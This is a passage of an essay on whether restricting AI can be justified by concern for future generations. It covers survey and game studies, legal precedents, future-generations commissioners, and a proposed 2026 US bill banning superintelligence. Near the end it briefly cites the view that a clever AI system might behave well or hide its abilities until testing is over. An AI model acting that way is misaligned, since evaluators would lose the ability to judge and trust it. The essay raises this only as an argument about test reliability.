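Psychologists have tried to separate concern for humanity's future from concern about deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison between peace, a war that kills almost everyone and a war that kills everyone. They randomly assigned 257 of their 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

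Far more people die in the first step, but only the second ends human history. The researchers therefore say that anyone who thinks the second step is the greater difference finds extinction uniquely bad. The other participants answered altered versions of the question, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
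|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe kills people, no prompt** | 23% | 19% |
| **Catastrophe kills zebras** | 44% | 35% |
| **Catastrophe makes people sterile** | 47% | 29% |
| **Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term** | 50% | 39% |
| **Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a long and very happy future** | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long term unless reminded of it, and they warn against treating unprompted answers as considered views. The study also included 71 people whose main cause was reducing such risks. Among those who saw the plain version, which had no reminder, and ranked the outcomes as expected, about 86% found extinction uniquely bad.

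Some participants may have read the reminder as a hint about the right answer, because it told them that extinction would leave "no future for humanity" and asked them to take this into account. It also gave only one side. A reminder of how many people die every day, and that AI might save many of them, could have moved answers about a launch the other way.

Most people could still care about later generations despite the low figures in the first row, since someone can think 6.4 billion deaths are worse than the loss of the future and still think the loss of the future is terrible. The sterility version is more revealing because nobody in it dies early. Even there, most people thought going from no sterility to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%. They may have been thinking of the living people who would want children and could not have them.

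*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the pain of those who died, and failing in our duty to protect future generations. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering.

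Many people think they owe something to later generations, but it is harder to tell how much they would give up for them. When the researchers asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority, 63% agreed. When they asked another 251 to rank eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

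The typical American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. The Chinese figures were 15% and 40%. These answers don't imply that the respondents would accept the 10% risk in the vote. For example, a resident who ranks fire safety below education in the city budget may still refuse to let a neighbour store petrol in the cellar.

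The numbers are also unstable. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how high the risk of human extinction would have to be to become the top priority, but first asked half of them the same question about the risk to a city of one million. The city question lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but the participants who were asked it gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. The judges should therefore be wary of putting survey answers like these into a formula for acceptable risk.

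### Sharing a resource with successors

People can answer a survey without giving anything up, so it also helps to see what they do when protecting their successors requires a sacrifice. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game for groups of five. The first group shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

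When players decided individually, 68% took ten units or fewer, which was no more than their fair share. Yet only four of the 18 games that went on to a second group still had a full pool. Two had a full pool for the third group, and none did for the fourth.

Groups could fail even when most people are considerate. Suppose considerate players take ten units each and the others take 20. In a group of five, one greedy player brings the total to 60 and ruins the pool, so all five have to be considerate. If each player has a 68% chance of being considerate, the chance that all five are is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

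The researchers then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, so three considerate players could overrule two greedy ones. If each player still had a 68% chance of being considerate, about 81% of groups would have a considerate majority. The real groups did better, and all 20 pools survived, because 88% of players now proposed a fair share or less. Perhaps more players held back because they no longer feared that somebody else would waste their sacrifice.

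The vote had to bind all five players, because if it bound only three, the other two could still empty the pool. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted for 15 groups when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. Other researchers later ran the game without voting in a laboratory, with groups of three and higher stakes. Again, most people cooperated, but no pool reached the fourth group.

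AI is a fairly close parallel. If a single company can launch a superintelligence, the caution of all the others may achieve nothing, and we can infer little from the launch about what most people wanted. A cautious majority might choose a rule that binds every company. The rule would restrain companies that still wanted to launch against their will, but it would do so for other people's sake and so would not be paternalistic.

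The game is less informative about how much people would sacrifice. Hauser and colleagues found that voting worked less well when a fair share was smaller. Each ten-unit cut in what the group could safely take lowered the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points. The wait being voted on would lead to many deaths, a far greater sacrifice than a few units in a game. Later players were also real people who would exist whatever the earlier groups did, like the recipients in Kopec and Bruner's game, so leaving them something shows concern for successors but not a wish for successors to exist.

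Voting also protects later groups only if most voters want to protect them. In the vote, every adult chooses to launch.

### What saving and spending reveal

Barnett thinks people's ordinary behaviour is a better guide than surveys. He argues that if people cared far more about humanity's future than about their own lives, they would save most of their income for later generations. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their families and give a small share to charity. They are also having fewer children, and they keep burning cheap fossil fuels after decades of warnings about the climate. He accepts that people have some concern for humanity's survival, but doubts that it outweighs their concern about developing Alzheimer's or their parents dying.

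His critics answer that a household's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives. If people in past centuries had saved half their income for us, we might be somewhat richer but hardly any safer from extinction. Someone can care a great deal about an outcome and spend nothing on it because spending would not help. The critics think people would refuse to trade a few extra years of life for a significantly higher risk of extinction if they could vote on it directly.

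The critics seem to be right that low saving is poor evidence of indifference to later generations. Few people pay more tax than they owe, but this doesn't mean they don't care whether their country has hospitals. The game also supports the critics, since players were more generous to later groups when a vote bound everyone. Falling birth rates are poor evidence too, because hardly any couples consider the survival of the species when deciding whether to have a third child.

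Barnett's point about public policy is harder to dismiss, because governments can affect the distant future. They plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would make little sense if nobody cared about later generations. But governments spend much more on living people, and often leave debts for later generations. This suggests that people do care about later generations, but only to a limited extent.

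Both sides could accept that description, but they would still disagree about whether the concern is strong enough to decide a case like the vote. The critics' imagined referendum is less helpful here than it looks, because it offers a few extra years, whereas on Bostrom's assumptions a successful launch would offer centuries. Many people who would refuse the first offer might accept the second.

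Bostrom concedes that people's stated preferences need not match the interests he calculates. Those preferences may include concern for grandchildren and for "possible future generations". Even if concern between living relatives roughly cancels out, as he suspects, nothing offsets concern for people who don't exist yet, because they can't want a faster launch for our sake. If concern for future people is common, it should make people favour waiting longer than his calculations imply.

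The AI Policy Institute's poll provides weak evidence of something like this. On Bostrom's assumptions, old people have the most to gain from an early launch. Yet 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The older voters may have been thinking of their grandchildren, but they may also have doubted that AI would give them longer lives, or disliked an unfamiliar technology. The question was also about AI in general.

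### What opinion can settle

To find out whether real people would vote as the imagined adults do, a pollster would have to tell them about both risks of extinction, the twenty-year wait, the deaths during it and the lives a successful launch might extend. To separate out their concern for later generations, the pollster could then give some of them a version in which a failed launch killed nobody but left everyone infertile. Comparing the two sets of answers would give some idea of how much of the resistance came from people's fear for their own lives.

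Existing evidence suggests that real American opinion is far from the unanimity in the vote. Most Americans want proof of control before a launch, and many would refuse one even if they cared nothing for later generations. A government that stopped the launch would be protecting people who had not accepted the risk, which Mill's principle allows. It would not need to rely only on majority support for the restriction. Majorities have often wanted to suppress their neighbours' religion, and Mill did not think that was a reason to allow it.

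What living people want can't settle whether the unborn have claims of their own. If every adult in a town stopped caring about its children, the children would still have a right to protection. And if everyone alive strongly wanted humanity to continue, that would be a good reason to respect their wish, but it would not show that people who never exist can be wronged.

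## Deciding who may restrict AI for people not yet born

Police and family courts can step in when a town's adults neglect its children, but nobody has a comparable job for people who will be born in 2150. The judges in the vote may be convinced that later people have a stake in the launch and still lack the authority to enforce that stake, just as a passer-by who correctly says your roof is leaking has no right to move your tenants out.

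### Consent from people who cannot give it

The objection that the unborn never agreed to the launch also applies to the wait, so if missing consent were enough to forbid a policy, it would forbid both. Suppose the judges impose the wait, and a boy born in its third year dies of leukaemia in its twelfth, when a superintelligence might have cured him. He had no more say in the delay than Sam had in the launch that killed him.

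The same problem arises among living people. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström considers extending this idea to engineering projects that affect many people. Giving everyone affected a veto would block almost every large project and stop the technological progress that made people richer. But Hansson thinks we should not call a process informed consent if individuals can't opt out. Häggström suggests that the closest comparison to advanced AI may be geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, since it too could affect virtually everyone on the planet.

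He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is the central issue and the voters understand it. He says we currently have neither such elections nor such voters. The adults in the vote meet both conditions, and they have said yes. Like every electorate, theirs leaves out everybody who comes later, yet few people think a parliament acts illegitimately whenever it borrows money or builds a dam that will outlast its voters.

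But later people can usually revise such decisions, by renegotiating the debt or demolishing the dam. Extinction can't be reversed, and later people may be unable to take power back from a superintelligence. So the living seem to have the most authority to decide for their successors when the successors can reverse the decision. This counts more against the launch than against the wait, but the wait isn't harmless, since the boy with leukaemia can't reverse its effect on him either.

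### Standing in for the unborn

One substitute for real consent is to ask what people would agree to if they could. Hospitals do this for unconscious patients, and it works because most patients want much the same things. It works about as well for children born before a catastrophe, since hardly any of them would agree to be killed in it.

Asking whether future people would approve of a choice doesn't work when they owe their existence to it. Ruth, who was born into subjection, might approve of the launch because she would not otherwise exist. If we had waited instead, the people living in her century might approve of waiting for the same reason. We could imagine asking all these people before they knew which of them would exist, but their answer would depend on whether we assumed that never existing would be a loss to them, which is what Finneron-Burns and her critics disagree about.

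Trustees don't need their beneficiaries' agreement. People have long been able to leave money in trust for grandchildren not yet born, and in England the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court approve changes on behalf of "any person unborn", provided the change would benefit that person. A trustee has to preserve the fund, keep accounts and put personal interests aside. Trusteeship seems a better model for the judges, because they would only have to avoid wasting what people in 2150 will need, without guessing those people's wishes.

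The trustee of a fund for unborn grandchildren can stop the grandchildren's parents from spending the capital, but has no grounds for complaint if the parents decide to have no children. Someone could likewise hold the world in trust for future people, but it is much less clear that a trustee could insist that there be any future people.

A constitution can restrain the living without anyone claiming to speak for the unborn. Many constitutions already stop a majority from cancelling elections, which protects later voters as well as present ones. People can also adopt constitutional limits on AI calmly, before they are tempted by a particular launch. But a rule made for later generations also governs them. Thomas Jefferson raised this difficulty in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and argued that every law should expire after nineteen years. The best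 candidates are therefore rules that keep choices open, such as a ban on gambles that nobody could reverse.

Constitutions also depend on living people to uphold them. If every adult has voted to launch, they could presumably also vote to amend the constitution, and the judges might quickly lose their power.

### What courts and governments have done

Article 20a of Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, mindful of its responsibility towards future generations. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court applied it to the Federal Climate Change Act, which required emissions to fall to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 but gave too little detail about later cuts. The court ruled partly in favour of a group of mostly young complainants, because Germany could emit only so much in total and generous allowances before 2030 would force drastic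 restrictions on these same people later.

The court held that people who do not yet exist have no fundamental rights at present, either as individuals or as whole generations. The state has an "objective" duty to protect them, meaning the duty binds the government without giving any particular person a claim. Living people had to bring the case, and they won it because of what would happen to their own freedom.

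A court that applied this reasoning to AI would want to hear from today's six-year-olds. It might also be reluctant to say how much risk was too much. The German judges did not find that the government had breached its duty to protect life and health, because they thought the legislature had wide discretion over how to protect them. They told the legislature to write better rules for the period after 2030, and within months it had also raised the 2030 target to 65%.

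In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children, acting through their parents, asked for logging licences to be cancelled. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that they could sue for themselves, for the rest of their generation and for generations to come. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed and did not cancel any licences. The children could also have sued for themselves alone, so including the unborn as plaintiffs made little practical difference.

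In 2015 Justice Marvic Leonen, of the same court, criticised the precedent in a case that lawyers had brought in the name of whales and dolphins. People who lose a lawsuit usually can't bring it again, so if a volunteer sues on behalf of the unborn and argues the case badly, the judgment might bind people who had no chance to choose a better lawyer.

International documents use grander language but have less force. In 2023 a group of legal and human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The principles define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and explicitly give no embryo or foetus a right to be born. In Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Christoph Herrler similarly argues that we must ensure that later people can exercise their human rights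 as fully as possible. Ruth could appeal to either, since she will exist and won't be free. If humanity dies out, the Maastricht definition doesn't cover the people who would otherwise have been born.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted its Declaration on Future Generations, a set of political commitments that no court can enforce, in September 2024. On the same day it adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has a chapter on governing AI, so governments considered later generations and AI at the same time but mostly in separate documents. The International Court of Justice was also cautious in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said fairness between generations should guide how states interpret and carry out their existing obligations.

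The court cases concern forests and greenhouse gases, and may not transfer easily to AI. The German judges had an estimate of how much more carbon dioxide the country could emit, which they could divide between earlier and later years. Nobody can give a court a comparable figure for the danger from the next AI system.

### A commissioner without a veto

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whose whole job is to consider people not yet born. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the post, and the Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations, but can't block a decision or fine anyone. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way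 to meet its goals, and must publish its response.

Powers like these are hard to evaluate. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, and he might have cancelled it even if she had not opposed it.

In 2001, Israel's parliament set up a stronger version, a commission for future generations that could examine bills and delay them by asking for time to prepare an opinion. The parliament let the commission lapse after one five-year term. A body with enough power to frustrate politicians needs some protection from them. Jörg Tremmel, who edits Intergenerational Justice Review, proposes going further than either country by adding a "future branch" to democratic government to represent future citizens when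 legislators make laws.

In the hypothetical vote, a commissioner like the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales would achieve very little, because the voters already understand and accept the long-term effects. In real life, companies often keep their evidence to themselves, so a right to ask questions and receive a published answer could be more useful.

### Spokesmen nobody chose

Anyone can claim to speak for people not yet born, who can't be consulted and can't object. An opponent of an AI launch can say that people in 2150 will want to be safe, while a supporter can say that they will want cures for dementia and that each year of delay postpones those cures.

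Leaving future people without a representative isn't neutral, because the decision then rests entirely with voters who hope to live for centuries if the launch succeeds. A trustee who stood to gain that much from gambling with the trust's money would have to step aside, and so would the judges, who voted to launch. A court could appoint two advocates, one for the later people whom a catastrophe would kill or subjugate and one for those who would benefit from an early cure. It could also restrict both advocates to interests that nearly everyone has, such as staying alive and having some say in how they live. That would exclude most of the views people attribute to future generations, such as those on architecture and immigration.

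A more serious worry is that the unborn can't dismiss a representative who serves them badly. Voters can remove a politician who ignores them, and beneficiaries can sue a dishonest trustee. Constitutional judges aren't directly accountable either, but we accept them partly because they give reasons and apply rules that other people wrote. Those safeguards may be enough for an official who can only delay a decision, but they seem too weak for a court that overrules every adult on Earth. It is also hard to see who would enforce the court's order, since the police would be among those who voted to launch.

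Power justified by humanity's survival may also never end, because that survival is always at stake. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and American presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. The usual remedy is an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to keep a restriction has to argue for it again.

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that expiry dates will be enough. Officials could keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who fully intends to get into cold water but thinks "not today" each time. They could do this without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant power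 or an international body with broad discretion. One answer is to make each renewal harder than the last, for example by requiring a larger majority.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Several of them would leave later people in more danger. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. Signatories to a treaty might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a sudden and riskier leap when it ended. Until then, the world would still face the dangers of existing AI and other threats that better AI might have reduced.

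A campaign could also backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. If governments ignored the warnings and nothing happened, people would ignore later warnings. Badly written rules could take up safety researchers' time with paperwork. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might respond to the pressure by playing down the risks and sidelining experts who worried about them.

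A pause could also fail by making the world worse. It might cause a recession that made people more hostile to one another, or convince governments that AI was too important to let a rival win. The authorities might need so much power to enforce it that politics became more totalitarian. In the worst case, people like Ruth, whom the restriction was meant to save from subjection, could be subjected to the people enforcing it. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban.

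Bostrom calls the failures on this list plausible but doesn't estimate how probable they are. They can't all happen together, since some require a pause that is too weak and others one that is too strong. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. Still, the judges in the vote have been assuming steady progress throughout a twenty-year wait, which a real court could not assume.

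Some pauses are easier to end than others. A company with a technical lead could use the lead to take extra precautions, and its pause would end when a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and military takeover. An international prohibition without military exemptions might avoid some of those problems, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, because if it worked, no one could continue the research anywhere.

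### Testing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would restrict AI far more than anything Congress has passed. It would permanently ban building superintelligence, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as a system that either outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The bill would also pause advanced AI, meaning systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, developers would need a charter from the department.

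Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still a useful test of the arguments about later generations, because a ban is about as strong as a national restriction could be.

The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence would protect living children and anyone born before a catastrophe. Because it covers disempowerment as well as destruction, it would also protect people who might otherwise be born into Ruth's position. In the real world, many adults have not accepted the risk, and the bill would protect them too. One can support it for these reasons without taking a view about people who never exist. The sponsors don't rely on the unborn either. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders'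 *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders speaks of "the future of humanity" and Casar of the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans".

People born a century from now might have mixed feelings about the ban. It would reduce their chance of living under a hostile AI, but it would also deny them any cures a safe superintelligence could have found. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar hopes the AI systems the bill allows will bring "medical breakthroughs", so later people would not lose all of these benefits. But a trustee acting for them would probably want a delay that could be lifted, and would need a special reason to accept a permanent ban.

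The bill's "permanent" ban would last only until Congress repealed it, so later generations could reverse it, unlike extinction. International agreements, which the bill would direct the government to seek, would be harder to undo. The bill also sets no condition for lifting the ban, though its sponsors' allies have been willing to set one. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill, quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sanders introduced that earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March. It would have stopped the construction of new data centres only until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

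If the ban had a condition for lifting it, researchers would know what they had to show, and later people would know when the reasons for the ban no longer applied. A supporter of a permanent ban could reply that companies would claim to have met any condition as soon as it suited them. That is a good reason to have someone else judge whether they had met it, but it does little to justify having no condition.

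**Would a milder measure do?** For advanced AI, the bill replaces the pause with a milder system of permission. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before releasing a system to the public. Congress could extend these rules to superintelligence. That would be enough if the department could tell which systems were safe, but Häggström doubts that current tests would show this. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and a clever enough system might behave well, or hide its abilities, until the tests were over. If he is right, approvals would rest on unreliable evidence, and a ban that lasted until better tests existed would be easier to defend.

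However, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out, the bill also forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system with even one "precursor" characteristic, defined as something that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six characteristics is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill seems to outlaw systems that companies already use.

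One argument for acting that early is that if AI systems could design their successors faster than people could check them, a law that applied only to the finished superintelligence would arrive too late. But the earlier a ban applies, the more harmless work it stops and the more precise its terms need to be. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This looks better targeted, although Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it.

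The penalties also go further than protecting people not yet born would require. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to twenty years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Long sentences may deter people who would ignore an order to stop. But the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, and when it is unclear whether a system has a forbidden characteristic, the department could order its developer to stop work before anyone faced prosecution.

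**Who would review it?** The new department would be the main reviewer, with advice from a board of AI experts. Presidents choose the heads of cabinet departments and can dismiss them. The pause on advanced AI ends when the department has its staff and rules, so a president who wanted to win a race with China could end it sooner by rushing through weak rules, and one who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The sponsors' summary assigns no one to represent future generations and sets no date on which Congress must reconsider the permanent ban.

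American courts would probably not fill the gap. In 2015 a group of young people sued the federal government over climate change and listed "future generations" as a plaintiff, with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2020 because it thought judges had no power to grant the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. Companies can get a hearing more easily when a rule costs them money, so judges would mostly hear that the restrictions were too strict. Congress could partly correct this by making the ban expire every five years unless lawmakers voted to renew it, and by requiring an independent commissioner to publish an opinion before each vote. The opinion would set out what later people stood to lose if the ban continued for another five years and what they stood to lose if it ended.
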